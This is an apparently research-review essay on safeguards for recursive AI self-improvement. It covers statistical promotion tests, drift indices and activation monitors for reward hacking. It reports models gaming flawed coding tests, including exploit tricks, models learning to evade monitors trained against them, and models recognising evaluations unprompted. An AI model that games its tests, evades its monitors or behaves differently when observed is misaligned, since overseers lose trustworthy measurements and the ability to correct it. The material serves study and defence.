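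Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent must infer that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules out this inference if both reason in the same formal system. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that a machine considering a change to its own code cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound. The agent could trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last.

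*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the obstacle by changing the usual rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief so that the theorem no longer applies. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes a weaker standard, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Even where the theorem applies, a system might prove narrower claims, such as that its successor's code never writes to the grader's files, or it might test the successor on held-out tasks.

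An experiment by Lu separates finding solutions faster from being able to solve more problems. An agent repairs small logic programs by changing their AND, OR and XOR operations until a checker confirms that the program computes a target function. In the larger programs, the agent can reach 2,187 different targets if it may change any operation. Trying candidates blindly takes 1,094 checks on average. If, after each failed attempt, the checker returns an input that the candidate gets wrong, the average falls to about 10, but the agent can reach only the same targets as before. If it may change only the operations next to the inputs, it can reach just 81 targets, however well it searches.

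Lu proves a general version of this. If a task was beyond a system's reach even with all the help its rules allowed, a successor can solve it only if what the system may use or what the checker accepts has changed. Anyone who claims a new ability should therefore be able to name the changed permission or checking rule, and an outsider can inspect both. A higher benchmark score alone does not show which one changed.

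Nor does a higher score guarantee a gain in use. Lu writes the condition as

G ≥ μ − b

Here μ is the average gain on the test, G is the gain in real use, and b is an allowance for the difference between them. More testing improves the estimate of μ, and statistical acceptance rules can control the remaining error, but the test data cannot show how large b should be. In Lu's example, a faulty test always reports a gain of 1 while real performance falls by 1, so b should be 2. Each further run of the test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

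A system also cannot work out a goal without any information about it. Suppose a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and only the chosen number is correct. Lu proves that a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, whichever number the person chose, must reject both until it has some information about the choice. The person needs to supply that information only once, and could do so when building the checker.

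## How can a loop avoid keeping changes that only looked better by chance?

A self-improvement loop scores each proposed change on a limited number of tasks, so some scores will be too high by luck. A loop that keeps every change with a new best score will therefore keep some worthless ones, even when the test is sound and no change exploits it.

### When every proposal is worthless

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how much apparent progress luck alone can produce. Suppose a loop scores its starting system and then 99 proposals, all exactly as good as the start. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new best score. The second has to beat two earlier scores, so its chance is 1 in 3, and the last proposal's chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of accepted proposals is

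½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the loop will report an average gain of 2.51 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a system that passes half of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points, so the loop reports a gain of about 5.6 points. An audit on fresh tasks would show no gain on average. With 1,000 worthless proposals, the loop would accept about 6.5 of them on average.

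The calculation assumes that the errors in the 100 scores are independent. In a real loop, all versions are usually tested on the same tasks and give many of the same answers, so their errors are correlated. If any two versions differed on only 10 percent of the tasks, the false gain would be about 2.5 points instead of 5.6. A proposer that learns from earlier scores may produce a larger false gain than independent errors would. Researchers can estimate the effect in a particular loop by running it with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and measuring the reported gain.

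In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) observed a loop keeping changes that only looked better by chance. A language model edited the prompts of three small Qwen models, and the loop kept any edit that raised the score on 40 arithmetic problems. The models' answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available. The loop still kept 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100 percent of those edits brought no gain, and the smallest model ended 4.9 points below its starting accuracy.

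### Three causes of false promotion

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three ways in which chance can lead a loop to promote a worthless change:

- Picking the best of several: the candidate with the highest score in a round is often the luckiest. If each of eight worthless candidates has an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test, at least one passes in 34 percent of rounds.
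- Testing many times: errors accumulate over a run. With eight worthless candidates in each of 200 rounds, a 5 percent test would pass about 80 of the 1,600.
- Adapting to earlier results: the proposer designs new candidates in the light of earlier scores on the same tasks, so the candidates come to fit the quirks of those tasks.

Testing many times and picking the best candidate would cause some worthless changes to pass by chance, even if every round used fresh tasks. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of passing a worthless candidate within 5 percent across 1,600 tests, the chance must be at most 1 in 32,000 for each test.

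This correction doesn't cover adaptation, where an agent uses earlier scores to build later candidates. Suppose an agent tries many small changes, each of which helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others. It combines 25 changes that each scored one standard error better by luck. If their effects are independent and add up, the lucky gain grows 25-fold but the standard error grows only fivefold, so the combination scores five standard errors better than the original. A worthless candidate chosen without reference to the tasks would have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of scoring this well. The combination therefore passes the corrected test easily, even though it brings no improvement on new tasks.

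### What earlier methods cover

Statisticians studied this problem before self-improving language models existed. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, which answers questions about a hidden dataset while limiting how much the answers reveal about individual examples. It draws on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to answers so that no single example affects them much. The answers stay close to the truth even when each question depends on earlier answers. However, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to many more than n² such questions using n examples.

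Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by revealing fewer new scores. They designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team can't use small chance differences to guide its next entry.

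The proof relies on counting the sequences of scores a team could see. If the margin is 5 points, an error rate between 0 and 100 percent can improve only about 20 times, and the Ladder rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. Together, these limits keep the number of possible sequences small enough for ordinary statistical bounds to cover them all. The resulting bound on the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it is large. With 10,000 test examples, 200 submissions and a 5-point margin, the formula guarantees only that the displayed best score is within about 15 points of the true value, with 95 percent probability. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder's scores stayed much closer to the true values than this, even under a deliberate attack.

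#### A budget for errors

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that the original Gödel machine requires with a statistical test. They set a limit on the probability of making even one false promotion in the whole run, such as 5 percent, and divide it among the tests. Test number k may use

0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

The first test is allowed a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. The total never exceeds 5 percent, however long the run lasts. This limit holds for repeated testing and for picking the best candidate, as long as every candidate's test counts toward the total. To keep the proposer from adapting candidates to the test samples, the method fixes each candidate before drawing new samples to test it on.

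In a short image-classification run, the method accepted a model trained with a lower learning rate, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher than the current model on the development images. The method rejected it because, in the confirmation test, it fixed 401 of the current model's mistakes but made 405 new ones.

Stricter tests also miss more real improvements. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a 5 percent test with up to 512 samples detects a small real gain 28.7 percent of the time, but the stricter tenth test in their sequence detects it only 4.6 percent of the time. In simulations with known true effects, their method made fewer false promotions than a separate 5 percent test for each candidate, but it produced a worse final system and used more resources for evaluation. Nearly all the false promotions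 it avoided were of changes with no effect, not harmful changes.

#### Betting on a candidate

PACE uses a test that works like a bet. It compares the candidate with the current system on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 each time only the current system does. It promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even though the test stops as soon as the stake reaches 20.

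In ZayxShawn's experiments, PACE kept fewer than one edit per run, while the simpler rule kept 13 to 21. When one proposal offered a large real gain, PACE kept only that one. But the 5 percent limit applies to each candidate separately, so false promotions can still accumulate over many tests. ZayxShawn leaves adaptation to reused tasks as an empirical question.

The table shows which causes each method controls over a whole run:

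| Method | Picking the best of several | Testing many times | Adapting to earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable holdout | Within an error margin | Within an error margin | Within an error margin |
| The Ladder | Within an error margin | Within an error margin | Within an error margin |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Only with new samples for each candidate |
| PACE | No | No | No |

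### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, controls all three causes while using the same evaluation tasks in every round. It gives the proposer only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, and no scores or results from the evaluation tasks. The proposer may use separate development data without restriction.

This restriction lets us count everything the proposer could have learned from the evaluation tasks. Suppose two promotions occurred before round 10, with eight candidates in each round. There are 36 ways to choose the two rounds with promotions out of nine, and 8 × 8 = 64 ways to choose the promoted candidates, which makes 2,304 possible histories. Once the proposer's development data and random choices are fixed, each history determines the current system and the eight new candidates. In principle, someone could list all of these candidates before looking at the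 evaluation tasks. We can therefore treat adaptation as testing many fixed candidates, and allowing a small enough chance of error in each test limits the chance of error across all of them.

For round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, the budget for each comparison is

budget = α × w × v / [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

Here α is the error allowed over the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p earlier rounds had promotions. The weights w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] keep the total within α however long the run lasts. For round 10 with two promotions, eight candidates and a 5 percent error level:

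budget = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

REUSE then runs a paired sign test, which counts only the tasks where the candidate and the current system have different outcomes. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a one-half chance of winning each of these tasks. The test therefore calculates how likely a fair coin, flipped once per task, would be to land heads at least as many times as the candidate won. REUSE uses half of the budget for this test and half for a lower limit on the size of the gain. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

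Suppose the two systems differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks. The candidate would have to win 113 of the 200 to pass a single test at the 5 percent level, 129 with a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests, and 143 under REUSE in round 10.

The probability that every promotion in the run truly improves the expected score is then at least 95 percent. This guarantee holds for any proposer, as long as the evaluation tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter and the proposer receives only the promotion decisions from the evaluation. It would not hold if an agent could read the evaluation files.

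### How large a gain can REUSE detect?

If the candidate and the current system differ on a share d of the tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect with n tasks is about

√[2d × ln(2 / budget) / n]

In round 10 of the example, with d = 10 percent, the threshold is 4.5 percentage points for 2,000 tasks and 2.0 points for 10,000. It rises with the number of possible histories, and by round 200, after five promotions, it would be about 7.2 points for 2,000 tasks. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of similar rules, thresholds must grow at roughly this rate. Otherwise, a proposer that sees only promotion decisions could use them to cause a false promotion.

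Developers can lower the threshold by screening candidates on development data and submitting only one at a time. K is then 1, and rounds without a submission don't count. For the fourth submission, after two promotions, the budget is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, and a test with 2,000 tasks can detect a gain of 3.2 points.

### Testing REUSE over 200 rounds

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen model with seven billion weights proposed up to eight changes to the program, such as a different learning rate or set of input features. The researchers compared several promotion rules over 30 runs, each with a different random seed, and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table shows false promotions across all 30 runs and the average final gain in percentage points:

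| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 tasks | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best positive result | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Build on any of the four best versions | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| 5 percent test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

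With 2,000 tasks, up to 20.7 percent of promotions were false under the other rules, while none were false under REUSE. The Bonferroni correction also prevented false promotions, but it rejected so many real improvements that the final gain was only a third as large.

The experiment does not show that adaptation to reused tasks was a serious problem. The Bonferroni correction made no false promotions either, even though it does not account for adaptation and its proposer saw the evaluation scores. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Avoiding false promotions did not produce a better final program than keeping the best positive result, because that rule's real gains outweighed its mistakes. REUSE did give more trustworthy measurements. With 2,000 tasks, the evaluation set overstated its final gain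 by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for the rule that kept the best result.

Unlike the other rules, REUSE also had a proposer that improved each draft on development data and submitted it only when the evidence there was strong, so each submission tended to be a large improvement. A variant without this step still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 tasks it promoted only about one change per run.

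Screening alone was not enough. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening so that more poor candidates got through. REUSE rejected all nine submissions that brought no real gain, and the 47 changes it promoted all brought real gains. Without the final test, the loop made six false promotions in ten runs.

REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain for the run, but this minimum can be well below the measured gain. In ten runs with 2,000 tasks, it certified an average of 0.74 points, while the measured gain was 6.38. The model proposed changes to a separate program, not to itself, so the experiment tests a promotion rule rather than recursive self-improvement.

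### Allowing some mistakes

The goal of preventing even one false promotion can be too strict when data is scarce. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of promotions that do serious harm. Its method, TRUST, makes the next test easier after each promotion, because one mistake among ten promotions is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also assigns more of the error budget to proposals that look promising, but the guarantee does not depend on the model judging them correctly.

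Gao and colleagues compared rules for accepting changes on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models, 200 validation examples and 30 rounds per run. When the rule was simply to keep changes that raised the score, an average of 45.6 percent of accepted changes brought no gain on separate test examples, compared with 2.8 percent under TRUST. The average final gain was 24.8 points with TRUST, 23.6 with the simple rule and 22.4 with PACE. One of the two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes across all runs, and the other accepted three.

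TRUST's results are much better than its guarantee. With the settings in these experiments, it guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30 percent of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more. The guarantee does not cover smaller losses, which could add up. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software that calls this kind of decline "bio-creep".

TRUST reuses its validation examples and applies a correction for how much this reuse inflates scores. Its guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues give no way to set it from data. On one benchmark, 23.3 percent of accepted changes brought no gain with the correction set to zero, compared with 10 percent at the default of 0.01 and none at 0.03.

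### A real rise in score can still come from gaming

All of these methods test whether a change raises the expected score, so a change that games the grader can pass if the trick also works on new tasks. In Zhou's self-play experiment, for example, the pass rate rose 22 points with no gain in accuracy, and that rise is large enough to pass REUSE's sign test even with an error budget of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Wu and colleagues warn that an error budget cannot fix an objective that measures the wrong thing.

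Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, add checks on behaviour to the usual check on quality. Their system asks a model to improve its response over as many as 20 cycles and compares each version with the first. It combines four kinds of change, each scored from 0 to 1, into a drift index:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Distribution measures how recent responses as a group differ from the original ones, and structure covers features such as length and lists. Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from a small set of examples that people had labelled for drift. The loop stops if the index exceeds a threshold (0.44 in the experiments). It also stops if a response breaks all of its explicit constraints, such as using valid Python or not inventing facts, or if the history of scores suggests a high risk of losing earlier gains.

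SAHOO was tested with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 each in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The coding and mathematics responses broke no constraints, but the truthfulness responses had 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

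The results from Sahoo and colleagues are weak evidence that the safeguards work. They argue that a loop without the safeguards would drift more, but they did not run one for comparison. Their report also gives conflicting figures, 27.5 and 91.5 percent, for the share of tasks that settled on a stable result within 20 cycles. The feedback to the model draws on quality scores that compare responses with reference solutions, so some of the gain may come from the reference solutions.

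The drift index also measures change, whether good or bad. A response twice as long as the original gets the maximum score for change in length, even if the extra text corrects a mistake. Because the index uses the model's first response as its baseline, a model that was already gaming its grader could keep doing so without registering any drift.

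## Can gaming be detected inside the model as training changes it?

The tests, judges and statistical rules described so far all rely on a model's output. Its internal activity offers separate evidence, because a model working out how to trick a test may compute something different from one solving the problem, even if both earn the same score.

Anthropic's interpretability team considers evidence from inside models increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). People who read the models' outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

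### Why a detector can go stale

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the token's hidden state. A probe turns a hidden state into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number h by a fixed factor w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the factors and the constant b so that text with a certain property, such as gaming, scores high and other text scores low. AI companies already use probes, but the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) check for misuse by people, not misconduct by the model.

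Each round of self-improvement changes the model's hidden states, so a probe fitted to one version may be inaccurate on the next. Researchers also need examples of gaming to fit the probe, and the model may not produce any until gaming has already entered the self-improvement loop. The detector in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for instance, is trained on activations from a model that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to game.

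In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often updates break a probe by fitting probes to two open models, then updating the models and leaving the probes unchanged. Duan evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Storing the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

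Most of the information was still in the updated models but had moved, and probes fitted to those models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled texts. It runs the same texts through both versions of the model and learns to convert the new hidden states back into the old ones. This recovered at least half of the lost performance in all 111 cases that needed repair. None of Duan's probes was designed to detect gaming, and each was tested on a single update, whereas a self-improvement loop makes many.

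### A monitor prepared before the gaming

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested whether a monitor prepared on one version of a model could detect gaming that became common only in the next version. It used Representational Effective Theory (RET), which summarises a model's activity in a small set of variables, much as temperature and pressure summarise the motion of gas molecules.

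Their model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose hidden states each contain 2,880 numbers. A small neural network, the encoder f, reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far from one layer and compresses them into 128 numbers called the macrostate, z:

zₜ = f(h₁, …, hₜ)

Because the encoder uses the whole history, the macrostate can capture a pattern that develops over many tokens, whereas a linear probe reads one token at a time. A second network, T, predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Training reduces the error

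|T(zₜ) − f̄(h₁, …, hₜ₊₁)|

where f̄ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. This encourages the encoder to keep the information that helps to predict how the model's activity will continue.

Nothing in this error refers to gaming, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a second term that trains the first of the 128 numbers, z₀, to indicate it. The monitor converts z₀ into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z₀))

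They tried the monitor in a coding environment whose tests had three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The instructions described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. The original model exploited them in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model exploited them in 970, or about half.

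Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared the monitor without training it on anything from the updated version:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,000 artificial responses to coding problems. Half used an exploit, and the others either considered one and rejected it or never mentioned one.
2. The original model read these responses while the researchers recorded its hidden states.
3. The researchers trained the monitor on those hidden states, with labels for the passages that adopted or carried out an exploit.
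4. They froze the monitor and applied it to responses that the updated model had written itself.

On 553 such responses, the monitor's AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995. It flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. This rule caught all 278 gamed responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 contained exploit-related passages. In one, the model settled on an exploit, but the response ended before it wrote any code. The monitor did better than a linear probe prepared from the same material. It also caught as many gamed responses as monitors trained on the updated model's own text, even though it was prepared earlier.

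These figures come from a model that gamed half its tasks, but an early warning is most useful while gaming is rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses were gamed and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch all 100 but also flag about 504 of the others. Five in six alarms would then be false. The share of false alarms might be lower, because discussion of exploits caused most of them, and a model that rarely games may also discuss exploits less often.

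### What one coding model can show

The experiment shows that a detector for an anticipated kind of gaming can be built before the gaming becomes common and still work after an update makes it common. It does not test unanticipated gaming, because the artificial responses used the same three exploits that the instructions described and the updated model later used.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu had also read some of the updated model's responses before they designed the artificial ones, and such responses influenced the alarm threshold, so the preparation was not entirely blind. The study covered one small update, in which reinforcement learning adjusted an add-on to the model's weights. A self-improving system might change far more over many rounds, and the researchers have not yet tried the monitor on other models or other kinds of misconduct.

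### Using the monitor to change behaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to steer the updated model as it wrote. Whenever the monitor's score rose above 0.5, they shifted the model's hidden state slightly in a direction that lowered the score, and the model generated its next token from the altered state. On 64 problems, gamed responses fell from 24 to zero and responses that passed the tests without gaming rose from 12 to 14, but more responses ended without an answer.

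Steering suppressed the three exploits but not every trick. With stronger steering, one program passed the tests by counting how many times they had called it and returning stored answers in the matching order, much like the lookup program in the median example.

Another experiment repeated the reinforcement learning with the monitor's score as part of the reward. Passing the tests normally earned 4 points, but a response that set off the alarm lost that reward, and each token that scored above 0.5 received a 4-point penalty. Gaming stayed near zero in all three runs, even after twice the original number of steps. The resulting models also solved more new problems without gaming than models trained without the monitor.

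A linear probe worked about as well in this role, so the result supports training with an internal monitor but does not show that RET's compression was necessary. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether preventing the gaming would also stop it from leading to other misconduct.

### When the monitor becomes a target

The main objection to training on a monitor is that the monitor may stop being informative. Training can lower a gaming score either by reducing the gaming or by leading the model to game in ways the monitor misses.

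Ustaomeroglu and Qu found this problem when they trained the model to lower the monitor's score directly, instead of using the score to adjust rewards. Gaming eventually returned in 10 of 12 runs across four kinds of monitor. By the end, none of the monitors flagged any of the 278 known gamed responses, even in the two runs where gaming had stayed low. The absence of flags therefore did not show whether the model was gaming.

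The RET monitor could still distinguish gamed responses from others, with an AUROC above 0.99, but its scores had fallen below the alarm threshold. A new threshold might have restored the alarms, but choosing one would require labelled examples of gaming. When training used the score only to adjust rewards, the monitor still flagged nearly all the known gamed responses.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in experiments on image and language models. The original detector stayed largely reliable when training could not act directly on its score. Where it failed, refitting it after training could usually recover the signal.

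*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports less reassuring results from experiments with a small Qwen model. Adjusting the rewards alone taught the model to evade a monitor, and most runs with a simple penalty still ended in gaming. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. The models, tasks and monitors differed from those of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

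Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a monitor works, partly because the pattern of its mistakes also matters. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of gamed answers. If the first misses them at random, any kind of gaming is penalized about nine times out of ten. If the second always misses the same kind, the model can learn to produce only that kind and avoid the penalty altogether. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors, which worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Better designs did help, and in two other environments some of them reduced gaming to its level before training.

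Leaving a monitor's output out of the reward partly protects the monitor, for the same reason that an audit's results should not affect what the loop selects. But discarding every version that the monitor flags still selects for versions that it misses.

### Signs that come before gaming

Some signals of gaming may appear before a model does it often enough for anyone to notice. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with flawed tests and measured real success with a more complete set. In their main example, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent, while the rate on the more complete set peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent.

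At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about programs and scored how well it judged whether a program was correct, predicted whether the flawed tests would accept it, and explained how wrong work could pass. These abilities rose in that order, before gaming became frequent. Versions of the model that scored highly but rarely gamed the tests tended to game them heavily later. They also found signs of these abilities in the model's hidden states, and removing those signals reduced gaming while largely preserving coding skill.

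A high score is a warning that a model can find flaws in tests, but it doesn't prove that the model exploits them, because the same ability could help repair the tests. When the researchers switched to rewards based on the complete tests, gaming fell but the ability remained, and gaming quickly returned when they brought back the flawed tests.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found an earlier signal within single responses. They trained a version of RET without gaming labels and sorted its macrostates into groups. On average, the model's activity moved toward the groups associated with gaming before the first passage labelled as gaming. However, some of the text before that passage may already have discussed exploits.

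### Reading hidden states as text, and recognising tests

A score shows only the property researchers chose to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead translate hidden states into ordinary language. One model describes a hidden state, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

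According to Lindsey, monitoring for misconduct that a model does not put into words is now one of the Anthropic team's main aims.

Anthropic used these translations to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. It had already studied test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in work that the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites as influential.

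Good results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests, because it may behave better when it does. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 20 percent of other cases. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misconduct is 10 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, although its conduct outside tests is unchanged. A self-improvement loop that selects for low measured misconduct could therefore keep changes that only make the model better at recognising tests. Hidden tests do not solve this, because a model can recognise a test without knowing its answers.

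Training data may have a similar effect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes research in which models trained on text about how evaluations are designed scored as safer on benchmarks.

Internal monitoring can help researchers identify the trials in which a model represents its situation as a test, and compare its behaviour in those trials with its behaviour in the rest. The comparison becomes difficult when the model does this in nearly every trial. If it did so in 950 of 1,000 trials, only 50 would remain for comparison, and those 50 might differ from the others in ways that also affect the model's behaviour.

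## What evidence would show that the safeguards work?

A safeguard works if a loop that uses it keeps fewer false gains than the same loop without it and still makes real progress. To show this, researchers need a reliable measure of real gains, which many self-improvement studies still lack.

### What studies report now

Chen, Zhu and Zheng took a census of this research in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Their search for papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract returned 173 records. They kept the 114 that described an implemented loop and its results, including failed loops. They read each study in full and recorded 30 features of it, with the passages that supported each one. The main figures cover the 90 studies that applied the term to their own systems.

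Of these 90 studies, 81 tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used in development, but only 54 (60 percent of the 90) clearly used test tasks that had not influenced any choice. Of the other 27, 14 also used the test tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report. Five used held-out tasks for only part of their main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the self-improvement loop.

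Researchers ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results in only 20 studies (22 percent). In 66, they reported a single run or did not say how many they did. Controls were also uncommon. In 33 studies, researchers compared the loop with another way of spending the same budget. In 17, they ran it with uninformative feedback or random choices to see how much apparent progress it would still produce.

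Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those. Only four of the 23 ran a swap test from identical starting systems with equal budgets. Three others used identical starting systems but did not state that the budgets were equal, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator.

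The census probably makes current practice look better than it is. A language model proposed the initial entries, and an independent human coder then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's entries. The two disagreed on 177 entries. A third reader, who did not know which entries came from the human, sided with the human on 174 of them.

One study in the sample later proved ineligible, and 22 of the rest applied the term to their own systems. Of those 22, ten (45 percent) tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and three (14 percent) audited repeated runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng conclude that the census overcounts studies with independent testing. The sample is too small to show whether the census figure for repeated runs, 22 percent, is also too high. The swap-test count is more reliable because a human coder separately checked every study that claimed a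 better improver.

The census covers only what papers report, and it omits similar work that uses other terms. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore also examined 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most of them outside the search. Five of the 20 audited repeated runs. Eight claimed a better improver, and one of those eight ran a matched swap test.

### Gains that did not carry over

Researchers can see whether a gain carries over by comparing scores from inside the loop with scores from outside it. Of the 90 studies, 64 did not publish the results needed for this comparison. Among the other 26 studies, 22 reported gains that carried over only partly or not at all. The 22 of 26 is not a failure rate, because researchers who notice a discrepancy have a reason to publish both scores, and because some of the discrepancies concerned a rival method or a rejected candidate.

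The Mendel Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness after comparing records of its attempts across tasks and versions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that its score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. When they froze the harness and tested it on other benchmarks, it raised the score by 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro, which involves harder repairs in larger codebases, and by 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

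The smaller gains partly reflect the change of task, since an agent may get much better at short exercises without improving as much at repairing large programs. With a stronger model, the same harness solved 96.9 percent of all 225 Polyglot tasks. Even if it solved all 60 search tasks, it also solved about 96 percent of the others, so it had not simply memorised the answers to those 60. However, much of that score may come from the stronger model.

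*ECG-RSI* (2026) trained a Qwen model over several rounds to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each round added 10,000 training questions chosen based on the model's errors on 3,000 feedback questions. The gains on outside tests shrank from round to round.

| Round | Error on feedback questions | Change in error | Average on seven outside benchmarks | Change in average |
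|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 32.8% | −6.9 | 43.22 | +13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | −6.0 | 46.23 | +3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | −5.4 | 46.61 | +0.38 |

The model's average score on the outside benchmarks rose by more than 16 points over the whole run, but progress nearly stopped in the third and final round. Four of the seven benchmark scores fell in that round, one of them by only 0.15 points. The feedback error still fell almost as much as it had in the first round, so feedback scores alone would have overstated the final round's gains.

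Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, used several outside tests to see how far a gain carried. Their loop rewrote an agent's harness using 120 legal tasks. They tested the result on 40 new tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work:

| Harness | Tasks used in the loop | New tasks, same benchmark | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
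| After unrestricted changes | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
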